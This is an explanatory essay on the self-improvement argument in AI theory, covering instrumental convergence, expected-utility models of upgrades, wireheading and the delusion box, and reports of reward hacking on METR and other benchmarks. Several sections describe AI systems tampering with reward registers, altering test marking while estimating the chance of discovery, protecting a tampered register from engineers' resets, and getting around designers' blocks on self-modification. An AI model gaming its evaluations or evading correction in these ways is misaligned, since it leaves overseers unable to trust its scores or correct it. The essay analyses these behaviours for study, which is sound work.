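# Would a capable AI rationally improve itself to maximise a fixed numerical objective?

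## The argument and its premises

The self-improvement argument in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a system whose choices all aim to make a fixed number as large as possible, such as games won, paper clips made or money earned. "Fixed" means that the system maximises the same quantity throughout its life, though the quantity's value can rise and fall. The argument is that greater intelligence would help the system raise that number, so the system has a reason to make itself more intelligent, whatever the number counts.

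If the argument works, a system with almost any goal would also aim to become more intelligent, even if nobody designed it to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that standard accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe often involve such self-improvement, but he thinks most systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

### The chess robot

The best-known illustration, from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. This aim does not refer to intelligence, computers or the robot itself, but the robot chooses its moves with a search algorithm, which looks ahead through possible continuations and picks the most promising. A more efficient algorithm would let the robot look further ahead in the same time, find better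 moves and win more games, so the robot has a reason to improve its algorithm. Omohundro adds that the robot spends resources on the improvement only once but benefits for the rest of its working life, so it gains more by making the change sooner.

Omohundro (2016) later reduced this argument to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if your goal is to play good chess, and you would play better with better algorithms, then you should try to improve your algorithms.

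A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps towards a final goal. The robot's final goal is winning at chess. A better algorithm is an instrumental goal, because the robot would have no use for one that didn't help it win more games. Omohundro also expects the robot to seek extra computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, which are instrumental goals too.

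The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the claim that agents with very different final goals might share many instrumental ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states roughly that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", by which he means that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. He remarks that most people have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns, yet nobody would call that a drive.

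The same caution applies to "goal", "reason" and "want" when the subject is a machine. Salib points out that readers can treat all such words as metaphors without weakening the arguments, as long as the system acts as if it had goals and reasons.

### Choosing by expected utility

Omohundro borrows his model of rational choice from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) gives the agent a utility function and a separate set of probabilities. The utility function assigns a number to each possible future according to how good that future is by the agent's own standard. For a chess program, the number could be the total games it wins in that future. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each action. The agent works out the possible consequences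 of each available action, including distant ones, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It then corrects its beliefs based on what happens.

An agent's objective is the quantity it acts to maximise. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can only compare actions by their expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

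Some invented figures show how this gives the robot a reason to rewrite its own program. Suppose that it has time for 1,000 more games and at present wins half of them. If it just plays on, it can expect 500 wins. It could instead spend the time of 100 games on rewriting its search algorithm, which leaves time for 900. The rewrite either works or fails, and the robot gives each outcome a probability of one half. If the rewrite works, the robot will win 80 per cent of the remaining games, which makes 720 wins. If it fails, the robot will go on winning half, which makes 450. The expected utility of the rewrite is

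0.5 × 720 + 0.5 × 450 = 585 wins.

Since 585 is more than 500, the robot should attempt the rewrite, despite a 50% chance of ending up with fewer wins than if it had left its program alone. The sum has no term for intelligence, so the improvement affects it only through the extra games.

### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement, in the sense needed here, is any change a system makes to itself, or to a successor it builds, in order to raise capability. It covers a good deal more than a program rewriting its own source code:

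- editing its code, or its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts);
- putting itself through further training, on new data or for longer;
- moving to faster hardware, or to more of it;
- acquiring better tools, as when a chess program adds a table of endgame positions that someone has already solved;
- building a new system to take over some or all of the work.

The successor is the system that exists after the change, whether it is a modified original or a new system. Salib distinguishes between two strategies. An AI might build a separate, more capable system that runs alongside it, or it might alter its own code, for example by retraining. If a company's engineers retrain a model on their own initiative, that is not self-improvement, even though the model has improved.

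The definition is this wide partly because a system blocked from one route to self-improvement could use another. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) considers what would happen if designers tried to block self-improvement by denying a system access to its own machine code, or by giving it a sort of revulsion to changing that code. He says a sufficiently capable system would treat either measure as another obstacle to its goal. It might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself. It might also add an interpreted layer, a second program running on top of the first, and change that layer while leaving the original source code as it was.

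### Where the argument came from

The idea of a machine that improves itself is about as old as the field of AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where self-improvement was one of the proposed topics of study. Hall also cites Alan Turing's "child machine", which people would teach much as they would teach a child until it reached adult intelligence.

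The statistician I. J. Good turned the idea into an argument. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined that people would educate a machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The better-known version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

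Good's argument concerns ability: in the 1962 version people ask the machine to design a better one, and the 1965 reasoning establishes at most what such a machine could do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's reasoning step by step and finds that it yields a series of ever more intelligent machines if each machine does what it is capable of. He therefore adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, active prevention or disinclination. A machine that could design a better one but had no reason to would satisfy every premise about ability without building anything.

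Omohundro supplied the motive for self-improvement in his 2007 talk, where he quoted Good's passage and claimed that any system which acts rationally "will want to self-improve itself". In the paper that followed, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) begins his case by arguing that some changes a system could make to its software or physical structure would help it reach its goals over its entire future. Because such changes last, he reasons, their benefits can be huge, so the system will be highly motivated to find them, and to study itself if it lacks a good model of how it works. He also argues that systems which do not start out as maximisers of expected utility would tend to become them.

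Later writers usually join the two halves of the argument. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list self-improvement first among common instrumental goals, then use it to explain how an intelligence explosion could begin, because an upgraded system is better at finding further upgrades. The halves can still be separated. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that an agent with arms and fingers, or any other versatile means of acting on the world that contains it, will in principle be able to change its own source code. They then ask separately whether it would want to. How fast a chain of upgrades would run is another question, and the answer depends on how much each upgrade helps with finding the next.

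### Seven premises

Omohundro's conditional claim about chess is hard to dispute. The broader conclusion that capable AI systems would make themselves more intelligent requires several more assumptions, which his example implicitly satisfies.

1. **The objective concerns outcomes and not a reading of them.** The robot's objective is the number of games it wins. It is not the figure in the part of its memory that keeps count of wins. If it were, the robot could raise the figure without playing. Raising the recorded value of an objective by interfering with the record or the measuring process is called reward tampering, or wireheading.

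2. **The gain from greater intelligence exceeds its cost and beats the alternatives.** An upgrade takes time and computing power that the system could have spent on its objective directly. In the figures above it used up 100 games. It must also do better than whatever else those resources could buy.

3. **This holds for a wide range of goals.** Chess rewards deeper calculation. The general conclusion requires that most of the other objectives a system might have reward greater intelligence too.

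4. **"More intelligent" has a definite meaning.** There must be a fact about whether the successor is more intelligent than the original. Often people assume something stronger, namely an intelligence score, a single number meant to say how intelligent or capable a system is overall. Chalmers adopts such a measure for most of his discussion as a simplifying assumption and then tries to do without it.

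5. **The system can tell where it stands and whether a change helps.** The robot needed a figure for its present rate of winning, another for its rate after the rewrite, and a probability that the rewrite would work. If those estimates are badly wrong, its choice may be too.

6. **The successor would keep the goal.** A stronger player that had somehow acquired a taste for draughts would win no more chess. Keeping the same final goal through a change to the system is called goal preservation. Omohundro himself stresses that a modification which subtly altered a system's goals could, from its present point of view, spoil its behaviour for its entire future, and he expects systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves for that reason.

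7. **Real AI systems choose in this way.** The robot is a thought experiment. The conclusion applies to the systems that companies build only if those systems select their actions, at least roughly, by the expected effect on some objective.

Some premises would damage the argument more than others if they were false. If an upgrade's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, the system has no reason to make it, though it may have reason to make a less demanding one next year. If greater intelligence helps with only a few unusual goals, the argument still holds for chess but not for goals in general. If real systems do not choose by reference to an objective at all, the first six premises could be true but would describe machines that nobody has built.

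### Two versions of the argument

People often confuse two ideas about a system that raises a number by becoming more intelligent. The ideas differ in which number the system raises.

In Omohundro's version, the number measures something other than intelligence, and intelligence is a means of raising it. "Intelligence" here has roughly Bostrom's sense of skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. The chess robot and a system that makes paper clips are both examples of this version.

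In the other version, the number to be maximised is an intelligence score. Suppose a laboratory builds a system whose objective is its own result on a large battery of tests. All its choices aim at a higher score, so improving itself is its goal rather than a step towards something else.

The two kinds of system can have reason to make different choices about the same upgrade. The chess robot in the earlier example has time for 1,000 games and will win half of them. Now it has the option of a much longer rewrite, which is certain to succeed and would raise its score on the test battery from 50 to 90, but would take up the time for 600 games. Even if the robot then won nine in ten of the remaining 400, it would finish with 360 wins instead of the 500 it could have had without the rewrite, so it should decline. A system whose objective is the test score should accept, and would have the same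 reason to accept if the rewrite left no time for chess.

Some of the field's vocabulary blurs the difference between how a system becomes more intelligent and what its objective is. For instance, the Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page defines "seed AI" as systems that people design to gain intelligence mainly by improving themselves. This definition doesn't specify a system's objective, which could be chess, profit, or the score.

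The second version concerns only one goal, so it needs no premise about a wide range of goals. It does require somebody to have chosen that goal, and it depends far more on the assumption that intelligence has a definite measure. The chess robot needs only a count of its wins, whereas a system that maximises an intelligence score has nothing to maximise until someone has defined that score exactly.

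## What the number being maximised refers to

The first premise distinguishes the games a chess robot wins from the register in its memory that counts them. As long as nobody interferes with the register, its count matches the number of games won, so an engineer who tells the robot to make "the number" as large as possible could mean either. The distinction matters once the robot can write to its own memory.

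In his 2008 talk, Omohundro notes that a robot told to increase the number in the register could add to it directly. He compares this to the rats that had wires in the pleasure centres of their brains and kept pressing a button instead of eating, which is where the word "wireheading" comes from. He proposes defining the utility function in terms of what the designer wants to happen in the world.

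### Wins, the register and the score

Imagine three robots with identical hardware and identical chess programs, each with a different objective.

A robot that maximises games won has a reason to play well, to find more opponents, and to improve its search algorithm if the extra wins justify the time. It has no reason to falsify the register that counts its wins, because doing so would not win any games. It may also need an accurate count to tell whether its play is improving.

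A robot that maximises the register has a reason to write in the largest number that will fit. If the register has 64 binary digits, that number is about 18 quintillion, far more than the robot could reach by playing. The robot then has a reason to stop anyone from changing the number back.

A robot that maximises its score on intelligence tests has a reason to do whatever raises that score. For example, chess matters to it only if the tests include chess.

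Omohundro's reasoning about better algorithms applies directly to the robot that maximises wins. The other robots may also have reasons to become more intelligent, but winning more games isn't one of them.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts the register problem into mathematical form. Its agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it is useful because nobody can blame its choices on a lack of intelligence. The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel through which it receives its reward.

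At each step an agent of this kind takes an action and receives an observation. Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged, and the agent can reprogram it at any step. They then ask which of four agents would use it:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
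- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, and its observations determine whether it has succeeded. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. It uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It mostly leaves the box alone, because using it would hide the parts of the world that it has yet to learn about.

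A short calculation shows when the reinforcement-learning agent gives in. The agent doesn't know at first whether a box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to there being one, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, since with probability *P* it delivers a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most

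*P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1,

which generously assumes that the agent would receive full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

An agent that expects half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that one exists. An agent that expects 90% of the maximum may not use it until it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure, so only an agent that already expects the maximum reward has nothing to gain from the box.

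Most of these results rest on informal arguments, not full proofs. They also depend on each agent calculating its utility from its observations alone. An agent that calculated utility in some other way might have no reason to use the box.

### Utility over a model of the world

Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what happens in the world. But a machine learns about the world only through its sensors and memory, so it has to work out its utility from those.

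Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent calculate its utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of observations and actions. It then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model. Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him even though he isn't observing it. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are.

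His main worked example is a tiny world with a hidden variable, which is like a switch that is either on or off. At each step the agent earns 1 if it guesses the switch's position correctly and 0 otherwise. It can't see the switch, but it can work out the position from two sensor readings. It can also overwrite both readings with any values, so it has a delusion box.

During training, the agent learns that the world usually follows a regular cycle, but that each step has a 1% chance of a slip that breaks the sequence. It also learns that overwriting the readings has no effect on the switch. If it overwrote them, it would stop noticing the slips, and its guesses would gradually become no better than a coin toss, worth 0.5 a step. The agent's model predicts this loss, so it doesn't overwrite the readings.

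Hibbard's result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's. Their reinforcement-learning agent gains by overwriting its reward because the reward is all it maximises. Hibbard's agent maximises correct guesses about the switch, and it makes fewer of them if it overwrites the readings.

The approach has limits, several of which Hibbard states himself. He gives two examples and no general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its sensors, so it would have no reason to protect them. The designer must also know enough about the environment to specify what the agent should look for in a model it hasn't yet learned. This is easy for chess, because the designer can program in a complete model of the game. But a utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model comes to contain something that matches John Smith and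 something that matches his health.

An agent might also have an inaccurate model. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that such an agent will have far simpler problems than wireheading, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their utility function. This is only a partial answer, because an agent could model pistols and hair dryers very well and still match "healthy" to the wrong thing. If it matched the word to the entries in John Smith's medical file, for example, it would have a reason to edit the file.

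### Would a tampering system still want intelligence?

In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that tampering could prevent self-improvement. They write that a reinforcement-learning agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may wirehead and "may not be able to become superintelligent", because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

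This limitation applies to AIXI, which in its usual form sits outside the environment it acts on, but it needn't apply to every system that maximises reward. Ring and Orseau drop the assumption in the second half of their paper, where the agent's code is part of the environment, which can rewrite it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) goes further and proposes agents that model themselves, partly to work out what extra computing resources would be worth to them.

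Ring and Orseau's agent collects its reward at every step, so after tampering with its register to set it to the maximum, it still needs to keep it there. If a system only needed its register to reach the maximum once, it would have nothing left to gain after tampering, which would be a reason to expect self-improvement to end.

Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the agent's code either stays the same or is replaced by a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output zero. While the original code is running, the agent can use the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step, so it maximises reward by keeping that code in place. They conclude that the best possible reward maximiser would behave exactly like a "survival agent", whose only objective is to preserve its code.

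This gives a tampering system some use for intelligence. Ring and Orseau point out that the better a survival agent understands its environment, the better it can plan to avoid danger. The reinforcement-learning agent can also keep learning while it tampers, because it needs to falsify only the reward, not the rest of each observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

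Whether a system should upgrade itself for protection depends on the risks of upgrading and of staying as it is. Suppose a system has filled its register and wants to keep it full as long as possible. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone will permanently reset it, so the system can expect about 100 years at the maximum. An upgrade would halve the annual risk and give it about 200 years, but engineers might notice the attempt and reset the register at once. If the chance of that is 30%, the expected time with an attempted upgrade is 0.7 × 200 = 140 years, so the system should try it. If the chance is 60%, the expected time falls to 80 years, and the system should not try.

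Self-protection can also discourage learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being deleted, it will never take that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes safe.

A register of fixed size eventually fills up, but a system might instead aim to record the largest number it can in a register it is free to extend. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest number the register can hold, so the system would always have a reason to acquire more memory, and a reason to become more intelligent if that helped it acquire memory faster.

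A system that can't yet reach its register might also improve itself to get access. Muehlhauser and Helm's claim is therefore most plausible for a system that doesn't model itself, or for one whose register is already full and well protected. Other systems that tamper with their registers could have reasons to become more intelligent, but those reasons would have nothing to do with chess.

### When the objective is an intelligence score

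An intelligence score is also a stored record. A laboratory sets the tests, a program marks the answers, and a computer saves the result. A system that maximises the score could raise it in at least three ways. It could become more able in general. It could practise the kinds of task in the test without improving much at anything else. Or it could interfere with the record or with the process that produces it.

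Suppose a system scores 50 out of 100 on a test and can raise its score in three ways. Improving its general ability takes 10 hours of computing per point. Training for the test takes 2 hours per point but stops working at 80, because the remaining questions are too varied to practise for. Altering the marking takes 90 hours, whatever score the system then records.

| Target score | Becoming more able | Training for the test | Altering the marking |
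|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 hours | 20 hours | 90 hours |
| 80 | 300 hours | 60 hours | 90 hours |
| 100 | 500 hours | 260 hours, of which 200 go on general ability | 90 hours |

The easiest way for a system to raise its score a little is to train for the test. But a system that maximises its score will aim for 100, and the easiest way to get there is to change how the test is marked.

The laboratory can change this by making the shortcuts take longer. If better security means that altering the marking takes 600 hours, the system should train for the test until it reaches 80 and then spend 200 hours improving its general ability. If the laboratory also replaces its questions with new ones that nobody can practise for, the quickest remaining way to reach 100 is to spend 500 hours on general ability. With these figures, the system has a reason to become more intelligent only to the extent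 that the laboratory has blocked the shortcuts or made them slower.

The risk of discovery has a similar effect. Suppose the system has only 90 hours and the laboratory will score it 0 if it finds any interference. Without altering the marking, the system could score 83 by spending 60 hours training for the test and 30 becoming more able. Altering the marking is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 17%.

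A designer could instead use Hibbard's approach and define the objective as the ability itself, as the system's model represents it, so that the system would gain nothing from a false result. But the designer would then have to specify what counts as ability, which is harder than naming a test.

### How current systems raise their scores

Developers train current AI systems to do well on measures that stand in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of software tests, which stand in for working code. "Reward hacking" is the usual term for scoring highly through a strategy that the designers didn't intend. It covers reward tampering and milder cases, such as a simulated boat that kept circling to collect bonus points instead of finishing its race.

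The effect on a measurement can be very large. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon": the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that the system completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. When METR (2026) ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

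| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's ability is the same in all three rows, so the marking rule alone makes the figures differ by a factor of more than twenty. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's published summary, but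 METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Rogero collects similar findings from other groups. The software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the system had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up the answer is another way to raise a score without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure.

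Telling a system not to cheat may make little difference. In METR results from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. Rogero reports that making tests harder to exploit does reduce the behaviour, though preventing every form of it is usually not feasible.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems engage in reward hacking more often. Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception, while results on the SpecBench benchmark showed less reward hacking among more capable models. Greater ability could increase or reduce reward hacking, since it makes both cheating and honest work easier.

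A system can learn to cheat without weighing its options the way the imaginary system above did. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a system that happens to cheat successfully during training becomes more likely to cheat again. Such a system may or may not have the score as its objective.

Training for the test is harder to detect because it breaks no rules. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the part of METR's scale covering tasks of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours rested on only 14 samples, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer could therefore raise a model's time horizon quite easily by training it on more tasks of the same kind. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose, and suggests that companies probably have other reasons to train on such tasks.

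METR has since changed its tests. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

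Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons like METR's dramatically overstate the length of task that AI systems can complete in real research. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google about how people use AI inside those companies. He explains the gap by saying that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. If he is right, a system could raise its score without cheating and still gain much less ability than the score suggests.

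## When greater intelligence is worth its cost

A robot that aims to win games still has to decide whether a particular upgrade's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Popular versions of the argument for self-improvement tend to leave out the drawbacks. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter".

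In a draft paper on instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that greater intelligence would be useful from the claim that it would be rational to pursue it. Gallow might find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail.

### Bostrom's case and its exceptions

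Bostrom expects many types of agent to seek cognitive enhancement because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. He makes this case briefly and spends most of his discussion on exceptions.

Some improvements in reasoning are of little use to an agent. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bookmaker could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The agent would pay $1.20 and get back $1. Philosophers use such "Dutch books" to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. But Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

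An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for knowledge or intelligence of its own. Maintaining intelligence takes resources such as storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

An agent can also have reasons to stay ignorant. It might have a final goal of not knowing certain facts, or it might benefit from other agents knowing that it is ignorant. For example, robbers have little reason to threaten a bank clerk if they know the clerk doesn't have the combination to the safe. Other people's preferences can also give an agent a reason not to improve itself. A machine whose owners distrust very capable systems may get more of its work done if it stays as it is.

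### When information is free

If cost is the main objection, one might expect a free improvement always to be worth having. The closest formal result is a 1967 proof by I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by accepting free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

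Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the result with a race between two horses, A and B. You can bet on either, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong, or you can decline to bet. You think the horses are equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents and you should decline. Now someone offers you an accurate weather forecast. You believe that A has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain and that B has a three-quarters chance in sunshine. Once you have heard the forecast, you can back the right horse for the weather, and the bet is worth

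0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25.

The forecast has raised the expected value of your decision from nothing to 25 cents. In general, if *E* stands for each thing the agent might learn, and EU for expected utility, Good's result is

Σ P(*E*) × (EU of the best action given *E*) ≥ EU of the best action now.

Without the forecast, the agent has to pick one action for every kind of weather, but with it the agent can pick a different action for each or still use the same one for all. The agent can expect to do equally well without the forecast only when some action would be best whatever it learned. Bostrom concludes that information has no instrumental value to you if it will never affect your decisions.

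Better reasoning resembles free information in this respect. A chess robot with a deeper search can still play the move its old search would have chosen, so a free upgrade should do no harm. But the proof assumes that the information is true, that it takes no time or other resources to obtain, and that learning it doesn't change the agent's options or goals. Bostrom adds that agents must not be transparent to one another, since others may treat an agent differently because of what it knows.

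Other philosophers dispute how far the result applies, even when information is free. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails under plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that "look before you leap" is good advice only when looking lets you make your action depend on the answer to a question. According to the traditional defence, which Wheeler describes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the quality of its choice.

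Neth's own objection matters most for self-improvement. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly, by adopting the probabilities that it previously assigned on the supposition that the new information was true. Neth argues that no agent should be certain of this, because how it will respond to evidence is an empirical matter. Suppose you think there is a probability *q* that the forecast will confuse you into backing the wrong horse. That bet is worth 0.25 × $1 − 0.75 × $2, or minus $1.25, so listening to the forecast is worth

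(1 − *q*) × $0.25 − *q* × $1.25 = $0.25 − $1.50*q*.

If *q* is more than one in six, you should refuse to listen, even though the forecast is free, accurate and relevant.

An upgrade changes how a system reasons, so the system has more grounds for this kind of doubt about an upgrade than about a weather forecast. Neth also notes that, as Good recognised in 1974, the argument fails when you are deciding whether someone else should learn more before they act. A system that builds a separate successor is in roughly that position.

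### A model of an upgrade

Most upgrades are not free. Suppose a system produces 1 unit of its objective an hour and has *T* hours left. An upgrade would take *c* hours, during which the system produces nothing, and would then multiply its output by *k*. The system will produce *T* units without the upgrade and *k*(*T* − *c*) with it, so the upgrade pays if

*k*(*T* − *c*) > *T*, or equivalently *T* > *kc* / (*k* − 1).

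The expression on the right is the break-even horizon, the shortest working life that justifies the upgrade. If the upgrade takes 20 hours and raises output by half, then *c* = 20, *k* = 1.5 and the break-even horizon is 60 hours. A system with 100 hours left should upgrade, because it would produce 1.5 × 80 = 120 units instead of 100. A system with 50 hours left should not, because it would produce 1.5 × 30 = 45 units instead of 50.

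This assumes that the upgrade is sure to succeed. If a failed upgrade would leave the system producing nothing, then at 100 hours the upgrade is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 100/120, or about 0.83. If failure would only waste the 20 hours, the system would still produce 80 units, and any chance of success above one half is enough. A successor that worked well but had lost the original goal would count as a total failure.

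Even if one upgrade is worthwhile, a second may not be. Suppose the system with 100 hours could follow its first upgrade with a second, which also takes 20 hours but raises output by only a quarter. It would then have 60 hours left and produce 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 units an hour, or 112.5 in all. That is less than the 120 it would produce with one upgrade, so it should stop after one.

With more time, the AI should continue upgrading itself. The table extends the example to four upgrades, each taking 20 hours and giving half the proportional gain of the one before.

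| Upgrade | Gain in output | Hours that must remain for it to pay | Total horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 25% | 100 | 120 |
| Third | 12.5% | 180 | 220 |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 340 | 400 |

Even tiny improvements increase total output over a long enough period. A 20-hour upgrade that raises output by 1% makes up for the lost production after 2,020 hours, or about 12 weeks. A system that expects to run for years and values distant output as much as immediate output should therefore make almost any safe upgrade of this kind, though a system that heavily discounts the future may have no reason to.

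Bostrom says that a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement in at least one special case, where it has a fairly unbounded goal and could become the first superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. That could give it a decisive advantage, letting it shape the future of life from Earth, and any cosmic resources within reach, as it prefers. The stakes are much higher than in the example with 100 hours. If *k* were 1,000 in that example, the agent would produce 80,000 units after a successful upgrade, and the attempt would be worthwhile if the chance of success were better than 1 in 800, even if failure meant producing nothing.

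### Short jobs and bounded goals

At the other extreme, Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This agent would be irrational to enhance its own cognition first, because doing so would delay the milk.

The same model covers jobs like this. A job that would take *W* hours at the system's current speed takes *c* + *W*/*k* hours with an upgrade. The upgrade saves time only if *W* > *kc* / (*k* − 1), which is the same break-even point as before. The 20-hour upgrade is worthwhile only for jobs that would take more than 60 hours without it. For a half-hour trip to the shop, an upgrade that made the system 50% faster would have to take less than ten minutes.

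Some people have suggested to Gallow that enhancement would have much lower costs for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. That is a good reply if, for example, the agent might object to being altered. But delay is a cost to any agent that wants to deliver milk quickly, and a more capable agent might well need less time for an upgrade.

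A system that did everything ten times as fast could finish a 20-hour upgrade in 2 hours, but it could also finish a 50-hour job in 5. A 2-hour upgrade saves time overall only if the job would otherwise take more than 6 hours, so the system still shouldn't upgrade. Speed changes the answer only when the system has a fixed amount of time rather than a fixed amount of work. If it had 50 hours to produce as much as it could, it should spend 2 of them on the upgrade.

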